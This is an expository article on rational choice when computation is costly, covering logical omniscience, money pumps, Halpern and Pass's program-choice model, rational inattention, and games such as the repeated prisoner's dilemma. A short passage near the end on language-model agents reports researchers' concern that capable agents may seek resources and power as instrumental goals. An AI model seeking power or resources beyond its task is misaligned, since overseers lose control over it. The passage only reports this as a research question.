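# Rational choice when computation is costly, and what it implies for AI agents

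## Why choosing well takes computation

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what its options will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. The standard theory assumes that an agent that has the relevant facts also knows everything that follows from them, immediately and without using any resources. For real agents, thinking takes time, memory or money, or delays action. Whatever an agent gives up by computing is its *computation cost*. Researchers in economics, philosophy and computer science study what rational choice means when that cost is taken into account.

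### Expected utility

The central rule of the standard theory is to maximise expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants it. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the highest total. In symbols, the expected utility of an option *a* is EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, *p*(*s*) is the probability of each state, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome of *a* in that state.

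The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to bring an umbrella. To use made-up numbers, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 10 on a day without rain and 0 in the rain, and carrying it is worth 6 either way. With a 30 percent chance of rain, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, more than the 6 from carrying it. The options are equal at a 40 percent chance of rain, and above that the walker should take the umbrella.

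Deciding whether to carry an umbrella takes little computation, because there are only two options and two kinds of weather, and the forecast supplies the probability. Choosing a chess move can take far more, even though neither player has hidden information. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play sixteen moves, eight on each side, from the middle of a game. A machine that examined a billion of them every second would need about thirty million years to examine them all.

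### Logical omniscience

The perfectly rational chooser of economic theory would not need those years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this imaginary agent as having complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to solve the resulting optimisation problem. This ideal includes *logical omniscience*, the assumption that an agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem of logical omniscience to a 1962 book by the logician Jaakko Hintikka.

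The usual way of modelling knowledge makes this assumption, though it is easy to miss. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern, 2007) explains that an agent in these models knows a fact if the fact is true in every world the agent considers possible. A theorem is true in every possible world, so the agent knows all theorems, including the ones no one has proved.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between two options that the standard theory of rational choice handles badly. One option pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6 for certain. The standard theory's only guidance is to compute the digit and choose accordingly, which no physical machine is likely to manage. Most people would take the 0.6, because they can't predict the digit and so value the first option at about 0.5.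 That seems right, but it doesn't follow from the standard theory, which assumes a logically omniscient agent who would already know the digit.

The puzzle is older than the field. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is a founding text of expected utility theory, saw that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if doing so cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether the attempt would end in paradox. Hacking (1967) replied that the difficulty was entirely general, not specific to π.

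Omniscience is unrealistic, and in some problems it is also incompatible with choosing well. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that can take a sure payoff of ½ or a second option, which pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the sure payoff in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows that it will take the sure ½, the second option is worth 1 and it should switch. If it knows that it will take the second option, that option is worth 0 and it should switch back. So no agent that chooses deterministically can both know everything here and choose best. The example is artificial, but games between rational players have the same elements, since each player's situation includes the other's reasoning.

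An agent that has to stop thinking at some point can only estimate probabilities in the time it has. The statistician I. J. Good called such estimates "dynamic probabilities". In their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald write that these "cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility theory" (quoted in Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, 2020). This is because obeying the axioms itself takes computation. For instance, two logically equivalent statements must get the same probability, but finding out that they are equivalent may take a very long proof.

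Someone asked whether 8,051 is prime can see at a glance that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. About four in ten numbers of that size that pass this test are prime, so 0.4 is a sensible first estimate of the probability. Trying 7, 11 and 13 without success raises the estimate to nearly 0.6. Eventually the division by 83 comes out even (8,051 = 83 × 97), and the estimate drops to 0. The estimate changed without any new evidence from the outside world. Under the axioms it should have been 0 from the start, but 0.4 was reasonable after one second of thought.

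Halpern compares four ways to change the models of knowledge so that they can represent such estimates: listing the agent's beliefs sentence by sentence, limiting knowledge to what the agent is aware of, counting as known only what the agent's algorithm can work out, and admitting "impossible" worlds, such as one in which 8,051 is prime. None of these determines which estimates a limited agent *ought* to have. Russell and Wefald left revising the axioms as an open problem, and in 2020 Critch and Krueger still knew of no satisfactory set. They also complained that most attempts treat the result of an unfinished calculation as if it were a roll of dice, as the 0.4 above does.

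### Coherence, and what can go wrong without it

An agent is *coherent* if its preferences fit the axioms of expected utility theory and its probabilities fit the axioms of probability. Gustafsson (2022) uses four axioms for preferences in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Roughly, they require that the agent can compare any two prospects (completeness); that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity); that mixing the same third prospect into two others does not change their order (independence); and that no outcome is so good or bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else (continuity). Whether a limited agent should be coherent at all is disputed.

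A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that is certain to leave it worse off. Gustafsson's example is an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, since each step up in rank costs only a little pay, but prefers assistant to full because the pay difference between those two is large. Starting with the full professorship, the academic pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 more to swap that for the associate post and another $20 to get the full professorship back. The academic then has the original contract and $60 less.

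The counterpart for probabilities is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets at the agent's own odds that loses it money whatever happens. Someone who pays 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if 8,051 is prime has accepted a one-bet Dutch book, and a seller who has done the division knows that 8,051 is not prime and keeps the 40 cents without risk. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) conclude in *Embedded Agency* that an agent can guard against every Dutch book only if it knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Extra time does not fully solve this problem, because for any sound theory rich enough to contain arithmetic, no program can compute probabilities that agree with all of the theory's consequences.

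An *instrumental goal* is something an agent seeks because it helps to achieve other goals, as most people seek money. Computing power can be one, though a logically omniscient agent has no reason to want a faster machine for its own thinking, because it would decide no better with one. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) points out that in a model that accounts for computation, buying a more powerful computer can raise the agent's expected utility.

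### Charging for computation and restricting it

The idea that a definition of rational choice should include the chooser's limits goes back to Simon. He was criticizing "economic man", who has well-ordered preferences and unlimited skill in calculation. Simon found no evidence that people facing complex choices do, or could do, the calculations that the classical theory requires. He proposed treating some of the agent's own limits as givens of the problem. An animal's capacity to compute limits its choices much as its speed limits what it can do, so part of what theorists call the environment may lie inside the organism. Simon's own remedy, which he later called satisficing, was to take the first option that meets a set standard. He left much of the formal work to others, who took two approaches.

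One way to account for computation is to deduct it from a player's payoff. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The game repeats forever, and each player must play through a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the current state and the opponent's move determine the next state. A machine that always cooperates needs one state, while tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, needs two. Every state in the machine reduces the player's payoff in every round, even if it is never used.

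Rubinstein made the penalty for extra states so small that it matters only when two machines earn the same average payoff, but it still changes the result. If a machine has states for punishing the other player and never uses them, its owner does better to remove them. Removing them also removes the threat that kept the other player cooperating. Permanent mutual cooperation is therefore not a solution of Rubinstein's game.

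The other way is to limit the complexity of players' strategies without charging for it. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Abraham Neyman set such a limit, possibly a very high one, on players who still strictly maximise utility. He showed that they can then cooperate in a game with a fixed number of rounds, where unrestricted players would defect in every round. The two results do not conflict, since only Neyman's game has a last round, but we should not expect limited computation to push behaviour in any single direction.

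Testing whether 8,051 is prime illustrates the difference for a single agent. An agent that divides by the primes in order finds the factor 83 on its twenty-third attempt. An agent charged for each division may go that far, but it should stop earlier if the next division costs more than it is likely to be worth, because it keeps whatever it saves. An agent restricted to ten divisions has no reason to save any, so it uses all ten and, if it estimates well, ends up about 70 percent confident that the number is prime. It is wrong, but no agent could have done better with that method and limit.

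Halpern and colleagues see charging an agent for computation and restricting which machines it can use as closely related, because suitable charges can lead the agent to pick the same machine that a restriction would have left it with. They think the choice between the two depends on whether the interesting part is the cost or the inner workings of the algorithm. Charging requires an exchange rate between thinking and payoff, restricting requires a specific limit, and either number may be hard to determine.

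Rubinstein acknowledged a gap in his model. It counts the computation needed to run a machine against the player, but not the computation needed to work out which machine is best. It therefore still assumes that the person choosing the machine is omniscient. If the model also counted the computation used in that choice, it would have to count the computation used in deciding how carefully to choose, and Savage's worry about paradox would return. Some later theories respond by dropping the separate chooser and judging the program by how well it does on the machine it has to run on.

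### How a language-model agent spends computation

The computation an AI system uses is easy to see. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works through a task in many steps. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes more computation. The agent can use tokens for reasoning, which means writing out intermediate work before answering. It can call tools, for example to run code or search the web, and each call takes time and returns more text for the model to process. It can also attempt the same task several times and keep the answer that passes a test or that most attempts produce. Researchers call the total *inference compute*, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. Developers commonly bill for it by the token, and it is often limited too, because the model can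 take in only so much text at a time and the user may set a cap.

### Where the theories disagree in practice

When computation is limited, a good agent should stop thinking once further thought is no longer worth the resources it uses. Do AI agents do this, or do they keep generating tokens regardless? It is harder to say how coherent an agent should be. Standard theory treats a preference cycle as a defect, but finding and removing one takes computation, and the improvement may not always be worth it. An incoherent agent may not lose money either, since anyone who wants to exploit it must first find the inconsistency and may have to pay for the search. AI safety researchers worry most about whether capable agents will seek resources and power as instrumental goals. Limited computation gives an agent a reason to seek more computing power, but it also makes long plans for getting it harder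 to work out.

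## Counting the cost of computation in the agent's payoff

Savage asked whether expected utility theory could account for the effort of thinking. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, the computer scientists Halpern and Pass (2011) do this by having the agent choose a program that picks the action, rather than choosing the action directly as in the standard theory. The agent still maximises expected utility, but its utility depends on both the action and the resources the program used to find it. Rubinstein's automata, in which each state lowers the agent's utility, are a special case.

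### The computational decision problem

A *computational decision problem* has eight parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *T*, the possible inputs, meaning the information the agent might start with
- *A*, the available actions
- Pr, the agent's probability for each combination of state and input
- ℳ, the programs the agent can choose among
- *C*, a complexity function, which gives the cost of running program *M* on input *t* in state *s*
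- *O*, an output function, which gives the action that *M* produces on input *t* in state *s*
- *u*, a utility function, which depends on the state, the input, the action and the complexity

The expected utility of a program *M* is then

EU(*M*) = Σ Pr(*s*, *t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*, *O*(*M*, *s*, *t*), *C*(*M*, *s*, *t*)),

where the sum runs over all states and inputs. The agent picks the program for which this is highest. In a bet on whether 8,051 is prime, the input is 8,051 and the actions might be "prime", "composite" and "pass". One program tries every possible prime divisor, another gives up after ten, and a third passes immediately.

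Halpern and Pass deliberately leave the complexity function open. It can measure running time, memory, the size of the program or the difficulty of thinking of it. The cost need not rise smoothly. In one of their examples, which represents a deadline, a program that finishes within 2²⁰ steps (about a million) has a cost of 0 and a slower one has a cost of 10.

Halpern and Pass include "impossible" states, in which 8,051 is prime or a program finishes sooner than it really does. These states are impossible because whether 8,051 is prime is a fact of arithmetic, and so is the number of steps a given program takes to find out. Without them, 8,051 would be composite in every state. A program that printed "composite" without calculating anything would then be certain to win the bet, and the agent would choose it. An agent that is 40 percent confident that 8,051 is prime gives the states in which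 it is prime a total probability of 0.4, so that program is no longer certain to win.

Making the agent choose a program before it sees the number also rules out the lucky one-word program, since a program that always prints "composite" will be wrong about some numbers. Halpern and colleagues point out that the agent may still not know how long each program will run. Using impossible states solves both this problem and that of the lucky program.

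### When to pass

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes an agent that sees a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and passing pays $1. If computation is free, the agent should always work out the answer, however long the number is.

An agent that answers with confidence *q* expects 2*q* − 1,000(1 − *q*) dollars. This is more than the $1 for passing only if *q* is above 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9 percent, so the agent should rarely guess. When the number is short, the agent can afford to make sure. For 8,051, it has to try at most the 24 primes no larger than the number's square root. At 4 cents per division, this costs at most 96 cents and leaves the agent with at least $1.04.

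Halpern and Pass also consider odd numbers between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹, which have 31 digits. Trying every prime divisor could take more than thirty trillion divisions. They set the cost of any real test at $2, which would use up the whole prize, so the agent should pass. Guessing "composite" would be right about 97 percent of the time, but because of the other 3 percent, the agent would lose about $27 on average.

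The agent can do better than passing at once by running a program that tries a few small divisors, answers "composite" if one of them works and otherwise passes. Finding a divisor raises the payoff from $1 to $2. Dividing a large odd number by 3 has a one in three chance of success, so it is worth about 33 cents. If that fails, dividing by 5 is worth 20 cents, then 7 is worth 14 and 11 is worth 9. At 10 cents per division, the agent should stop after dividing by 7 and pass if no divisor has worked, which earns it about $1.32 on average.

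Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Beyond about 2,900 binary digits, more than 99.9 percent of odd numbers are composite, so the agent should say "composite" without testing the number instead of passing. As Halpern and Pass intend, this analysis applies to someone working by hand; modern algorithms test a 31-digit number almost instantly.

### Biases that save computation

Halpern and Pass use the same model to argue that some well-known biases can be rational. One is the *status quo bias*, people's tendency to keep what they have. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older faculty who already had a plan enrolled in the new ones much less often than new faculty did. Samuelson and Zeckhauser, who reported this, noted that analysing the options carefully is itself a decision. In Halpern and Pass's version, a program decides how many plans to analyse, and each analysis lowers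 the payoff. It can choose only a plan it has analysed or the current one, which the professor already knows from experience.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a professor's current plan is worth 70, a new plan is equally likely to be worth 60 or 78, and analysing the new plan reduces the payoff by 5. The analysis would lead to a gain of 8 half the time, so it is worth 4 on average and the professor should not do it. A new colleague with no plan to fall back on expects 69 from the new plan, so she should analyse it despite the loss of 5. Neither is making a mistake, and they can have identical tastes.

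Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found that the bias was sometimes stronger when there were more alternatives. Halpern and Pass can reproduce this too, but only by adding a set-up cost that grows with the number of plans. This explanation is less convincing, because without that extra cost a longer list would give the professor more reason to look.

People also tend to give early evidence too much weight, and many ignore new evidence once they feel sure. Halpern and Pass explain this with a small cost of taking in information. In their model, a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent can read a series of independent signals, each of which matches the bit with the same probability, above one half. The agent then guesses the bit. It earns 1 if it is right and loses *c* for every signal it has read. The chance that the majority of signals is wrong shrinks exponentially as the agent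 reads more, so eventually the next signal is worth less than *c*.

If each signal is right 70 percent of the time, the majority of one, three, five and seven signals is right about 70, 78, 84 and 87 percent of the time. If a correct answer is worth 1 and reading each signal subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, going from three signals to five adds 0.053 and subtracts 0.04, but going from five to seven adds only 0.037 and subtracts the same 0.04. An agent that fixes the number in advance should therefore read five and ignore the rest, even if all the later ones would have pointed the other way.

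*Belief polarisation* occurs when two people hear the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose two jurors each stop listening once they are 90 percent sure. Each piece of evidence is right three times in four, so it triples the odds in favour of whatever it supports. One juror starts 60 percent sure that the defendant is guilty and the other 40 percent. Two pieces of evidence for guilt bring them to 93 and 86 percent, so the first juror stops listening. The second hears four more pieces, all for innocence, and stops at 93 percent sure that the defendant is innocent. If the first juror had kept listening, both would have leaned strongly towards innocence.

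These examples show that a biased-looking rule can be the best one for an agent when thinking takes something off its payoff. They don't show that people have the bias for this reason. If people do, making evidence easier to absorb should weaken the effect of first impressions, just as the agent above should read eleven signals instead of five if reading each one took 0.01 off its payoff instead of 0.02. If people ignored late evidence just as much when it was effortless to read, the explanation would be wrong.

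### What information and speed are worth

Decision theorists measure the *value of information* by how much it raises the agent's expected utility. Halpern and Pass give the example of an investor who can buy a bond worth 1 or a stock that is worth 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 otherwise. The stock's expected utility is 2/3, less than the bond's, so the investor buys the bond. An investor who will learn in advance how the stock turns out can expect 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/3, so the information is worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

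This measure fails for information that only makes a calculation easier. Halpern and Pass describe a safe that contains a secret number, and learning the number is worth $1,000,000. The combination has 40 binary digits. Most people would pay a lot for the first 20 digits, but these give no information about the number inside, so by the standard measure they are worth nothing.

The *value of computational information* compares programs instead of actions:

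E[max EU(*M* given *q*)] − max EU(*M*),

where *q* is what the agent learns, both maxima are over the available programs, and the outer expectation averages over everything the agent might learn. (Halpern and Pass use the supremum, or least upper bound, since an infinite set of programs may not contain a best one.) Suppose that the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations. There are 2⁴⁰ in all, so without help its chance of success is about one in a million and its expected gain is 95 cents. If it knows 20 digits it can try every remaining combination and is certain to succeed. The digits are worth about $999,999.

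Almost all of that value comes from the later digits, because each further digit doubles the chance of success. Knowing ten digits raises the chance to only 1 in 1,024, which is worth about $977.

The value of an algorithm also depends on how well the agent can do without it. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent earns 10 for correctly saying whether a number is prime and 1 for declining to answer. If primes and composites are equally likely, learning a fast and reliable test is worth close to 9. If the number is chosen at random from those below 2⁴⁰, the test is worth little, because nearly all such numbers are composite and always answering "composite" already earns close to 10.

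The formula lets the agent pick a new program after it receives the information. Halpern and Pass also give a version in which the agent must commit to one program beforehand, and that program has to compute what to do with whatever information arrives. They prefer the first version when the agent can do a lot of computation on the problem after receiving the information.

The *value of computational speedup* is the best expected utility the agent can reach with a machine that is faster by at most a given amount, minus the best it can reach now. A function *p* sets the limit. A new complexity function *C*′ is at most a *p*-speedup of the current one, *C*, if *C*′ ≤ *C* ≤ *p*(*C*′) for every program, input and state. If *p* doubles its input, the new machine is at most twice as fast.

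In the safe example, a machine twice as fast could try twice as many combinations, which is worth another 95 cents. One about a million times as fast would be worth as much as the 20 digits. In the bet on a prime, suppose that a conclusive test costs the agent *k* dollars and that a machine twice as fast halves the cost. If *k* is 0.40, the faster machine saves 20 cents. If *k* is 10, the faster machine is worth nothing, because the agent would still pass rather than spend $5 on the test. The faster machine is worth most, 50 cents, when *k* is 1 and testing and passing are equally good for the agent. More computing power can therefore be worthless for a problem far out of reach, and worth little for one that is already easy.

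Halpern and Pass introduced this measure to prove a result about *zero-knowledge proofs*. In such a proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, someone can show that a number is the product of two primes while keeping the primes secret. The listener could have reconstructed its side of the exchange alone, with some extra computation. Halpern and Pass prove that the conversation is therefore never worth more to the listener than a suitable speedup of its computer. This result assumes that the listener already knows how much computation each program takes and what it outputs, and that it never prefers to compute more.

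### Paying to depart from a default

A complexity function can take almost any form. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive a specific cost from a few assumptions. Their agent starts with default probabilities for what it would do without thinking, and changing them has a cost. They assume that the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on the probability of the part that remains, that less probable parts cost more, and that narrowing down in two steps costs the same as doing it in one. Halving eight equally likely possibilities three times leaves one, so picking one out of eight must cost three times as much as picking one out of two. Only a logarithm satisfies these assumptions, so narrowing down to a part with probability *p* costs −(1/β) log *p*, where 1/β is the cost per unit of information.

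The agent then chooses its probabilities *p*(*a*) for the actions to maximise

Σ *p*(*a*)*U*(*a*) − (1/β) Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)).

The first sum is expected utility, and *p*₀ is the default. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the agent keeps to its default.

At the best choice, shifting a little probability from one action to another must change the expected utility and the charge by the same amount. Otherwise the agent could gain by shifting some. This means that *U*(*a*) − (1/β)[log(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)) + 1] has the same value for every action. Solving for *p*(*a*), and scaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives

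*p*(*a*) = *p*₀(*a*)e^(β*U*(*a*)) / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ *p*₀(*b*)e^(β*U*(*b*)).

*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) gives this derivation and shows that no other probabilities do as well. The decision's net value, after the charge, is (1/β) log *Z*.

Take two actions with utilities 1 and 0 and a default of 50 percent each. The agent picks the better one with probability e^β/(e^β + 1):

| β | Chance of the better action | Charge | Net value |
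|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.13 | 0.86 |

As β grows, the charge per unit of information falls and the agent comes closer to the standard theory's perfect chooser. The total charge rises at first and then falls, because the agent uses more information but the charge for each unit is smaller. The agent's choices also depend on its default. If it takes the better action only 10 percent of the time by default, then at β = 2 it still takes that action just 45 percent of the time.

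The agent need not do this calculation itself. Ortega and Braun describe an agent that draws options at random until its resources run out, keeping the best it has seen. With two equally likely options, *m* draws find the better one with probability 1 − (½)^*m*. Two draws therefore correspond to a β of about 1.1, and three to about 1.9. For larger sets of options, Ortega and Braun prove that the difference between the two rules shrinks exponentially as the number of draws grows. But with many draws, both rules pick the best option almost every time, so we can learn little from the theorem about agents that search only briefly. The thermodynamics in their title is mostly an analogy. As *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) explains, the agent solves the same mathematical problem as a physical system minimising its free energy, but it has no literal temperature.

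The economist Christopher Sims introduced *rational inattention*, a theory that applies a similar penalty to learning about the world. The agent can ask any questions before choosing, but its payoff falls in proportion to how much the answers reduce its uncertainty on average. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay proved that the agent's choices then follow the same exponential rule, with how often it chooses each action overall in place of a fixed default. These frequencies depend on the options and on what the agent expects.

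Suppose an employer gains 1 from hiring a good applicant, loses 1 from hiring a bad one and gets 0 from rejecting someone. Each unit of information it gathers about an applicant lowers its payoff by 0.91. If half of the applicants are good, the best policy hires 75 percent of the good ones and 25 percent of the bad ones. If 60 percent are good, it hires 87.5 percent of the good ones and about 44 percent of the bad ones. If at least 75 percent are good, the employer should hire everyone without reading any applications. A bad applicant is thus better off in a group with a good reputation. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) point out in *Rational Inattention* that the employer expects more from such a group and also adjusts how it pays attention, which adds to the advantage.

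An old puzzle about buses shows why it matters where the default comes from. Someone is equally likely to take the train or the bus, and the company adds a second bus that differs only in colour. If the default is equal for all three options, the exponential rule gives each a probability of one third, so the chance of taking the train falls for no good reason. A rationally inattentive traveller has no reason to spend attention on telling the buses apart and still takes the train half the time.

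The charge for information is easier to work with than a general complexity function, but it depends on how much uncertainty the agent removes, not on how much computation that takes. For an agent that starts with complete uncertainty about whether a number is prime, the charge for reaching the right answer is the same for 8,051 as for a 31-digit number, because there are two possible answers in both cases. In the safe example, learning the first 20 digits halves the information the agent still needs, but it cuts the number of combinations left to try about a millionfold. Ortega and Braun left it to future work to connect their charge with the time and memory that algorithms use.

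Some experiments also count against this measure. Maćkowiak and colleagues report that people find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90, although the two tasks are equally hard by this measure if the two possibilities are equally likely in both cases. They still consider the measure a good benchmark for situations in which people can ask exactly the question they want answered. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) treats the KL divergence as one member of a large family of measures, each of which leads to a different trade-off between loss and information.

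### Whether costs can explain anything

A theory that lets the modeller choose the costs may be able to explain any behaviour. Halpern and Pass raise this objection themselves. Any strategy that a program can carry out, even one that looks foolish, is optimal if the modeller assigns a high enough cost to every other program.

Halpern and Pass reply that people keep using strategies they know to be inferior because switching takes effort, so a model with switching costs describes something real. They also say that the framework was never meant to restrict behaviour by itself, and that specific, plausible costs do that. This is a fair defence of the framework, but establishing any particular explanation requires measuring the cost separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Halpern and Pass suggest experiments to do this.

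Even an unknown cost can be tested if it stays the same from one decision to the next. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) describes a condition that the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proposed for rational inattention: an agent should not be able to raise its total payoff by exchanging its patterns of attention between decision problems. Suppose someone answers correctly 90 percent of the time when $1 is at stake and 70 percent of the time when $10 is at stake, on questions that are otherwise alike. The expected winnings are $0.90 + $7.00 = $7.90. Swapping the two levels of attention would raise them to $0.70 + $9.00 = $9.70 at the same total cost. The original behaviour therefore can't be optimal under any cost of information that stays the same across the two problems, though a modeller who lets the cost vary freely between problems can still fit any behaviour.

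Like Rubinstein, Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their model doesn't count the computation the agent needs to find the best program. It also doesn't count the computation needed to work out probabilities and utilities, including the probability that a given program will halt within 10,000 steps. They think this is reasonable for agents with enough experience to know how the programs behave. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend rational inattention similarly. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day has learned where to look. They expect the theory to fit less well for someone who hasn't, such as a driver who sees the car in front burst a tyre and spin.

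Halpern and Pass sketch a way to count the cost of choosing the program too, while limiting the regress this could start. The agent starts with a few programs it understands, including "thinking", which may produce further programs or better estimates for the ones it has. The agent can act whenever it believes it has enough good alternatives, or go back to thinking. They did not work this out in full, and they note that if the agent has to compute its probabilities and utilities, it is unclear what counts as an optimal decision before it has done so.

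## Games between players who pay to compute

In a game, the best program for one player depends on the programs the others run. Because of this, computation costs can leave a game without any stable outcome, and they can make cooperation stable where the standard theory rules it out.

### Machine games

Halpern and Pass extend their decision model to several players in what they call a *machine game*. Each player receives private information and chooses a program that turns it into a move. The player's payoff can depend on everyone's private information and moves, and on the complexity of everyone's programs. A player may therefore care about being faster than a rival, as on a quiz show where the first to press the buzzer gets to answer.

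A *Nash equilibrium* of a machine game is a choice of program for each player such that no player could raise their own expected payoff by switching programs while the others keep theirs. Game theorists sometimes settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching. Computation costs can justify this, because if finding or adopting a new program costs more than ε, no player has a reason to switch, and the approximate equilibrium is exact once that cost is counted.

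### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and a draw gives both players 0. In the only equilibrium of the ordinary game, both players choose each move a third of the time. Halpern and Pass change the game by subtracting 1 from a player's payoff for using a deterministic program and 2 for using one that randomises.

If a player randomises, their expected payoff before costs is an average over the moves in the mix, so at least one of those moves does as well as the mix. A program that always plays that move costs 1 less, so no player randomises in an equilibrium. For example, against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every program breaks even before costs, so always playing rock earns −1 and randomising earns −2. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them isn't winning and would do better by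 switching to the move that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium, whatever the exact charges, as long as randomising costs more.

A limit on free computation has the same effect. Suppose that only the first 10,000 steps are free. A program that tosses at most *T* fair coins can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^*T*, so it cannot produce one third. The program could toss two coins, assign a move to each of three results and toss again on two tails, but there is no limit to how many tosses this might take. If it stops after 10,000 tails and plays rock, the opponent can gain by always playing paper. The gain has about 3,000 zeros after the decimal point, so this is an approximate equilibrium for all practical purposes.

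Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium does exist if picking a program at random counts as no computation beyond running that program. The game must also have finitely many possible inputs, and its probabilities and payoffs must be computable. The players must choose from a finite set of deterministic programs and the computable random mixtures of them.

The proof treats each deterministic program as a move in an ordinary finite game. John Nash had shown that every such game has an equilibrium in which players may choose their moves at random, but the probabilities might be numbers that no program can compute. Halpern and Pass write the conditions for an equilibrium as a finite list of polynomial inequalities. A theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg implies that if such a list has a solution in the real numbers, it also has one in the computable numbers. It is reasonable to assume that randomising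 is free for software with a random number generator, but less so for people, who are bad at producing random sequences.

### Cooperation when counting is costly

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a computation cost can create an equilibrium rather than destroy one. Two players choose to cooperate or defect in each of *N* rounds, and both know *N*. In Halpern and Pass's version, each player gets 3 in a round if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5.

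Without computation costs, reasoning backwards from the end (*backward induction*) rules out cooperation. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore earns no later reward, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round. In experiments, people often cooperate anyway, and they earn more than players who follow this argument.

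Halpern and Pass give each program the opponent's previous move as an input. Tit for tat then needs no memory of its own. A program that does use memory costs its owner at least α. A payoff in round *m* counts for δ^*m* times its face value, where δ is a discount factor below 1. Tit for tat against tit for tat is an equilibrium if

α ≥ 2δ^*N*, δ > 0.5 and *N* > 2.

The most profitable reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which raises the last payoff from 3 to 5, a gain of 2δ^*N* after discounting. But the player has to count rounds to know which is the last, and counting takes memory. If that memory costs at least 2δ^*N*, the player gains nothing overall by counting.

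A program without memory can't tell which round is the last. If it defects in an earlier round *k*, its owner gains 2δ^*k* but then loses at least 6δ^(*k*+1) when the opponent retaliates, because the next payoff falls from 3 to −3 or less. A program that defects at random may first defect in the last round, but in a game of more than two rounds it is at least as likely to do so earlier. Defecting one round too soon causes a net loss of 6δ^*N* − 2δ^(*N*−1), which is larger than the 2δ^*N* gained by defecting in the last round if δ is above 0.5.

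With a discount factor of 0.9 and 20 rounds, the threshold for the memory cost is 2 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.24. Cooperating throughout earns each player about 23.7, so a memory cost of about 1 percent of that is enough. With only three rounds, the threshold is 1.46, because the last round is discounted much less.

Rubinstein's charge for states destroyed cooperation because players could reduce the charge by dropping punishments they never used. In Halpern and Pass's model, a program that always cooperates is charged no less than tit for tat, so players save nothing by dropping the punishment. Halpern and Pass also prefer their explanation to Neyman's, because the equilibria that sustain cooperation under his limit need large and complicated automata. But their result shows only that cooperation can be stable. Always defecting needs no memory either, and if both players do it, neither gains by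 switching.

If only one player pays for memory, that player uses tit for tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. At face value, the defection raises the payoff of the player with free memory by 2 and lowers the other's by 8. This is stable only if the memory charge is higher than when both players pay. In the 20-round example it must be about 0.51, because the paying player could now gain by defecting in both of the last two rounds.

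### Randomness that is good enough

When a game rewards unpredictability, a player only needs to be unpredictable to the opponent at hand. Halpern and Pass cite a study by Walker and Wooders, who found that professional tennis players switch between serving left and right more often than they would if they chose at random. A receiver could exploit this in principle, but looking for the pattern takes concentration the receiver also needs to return the ball.

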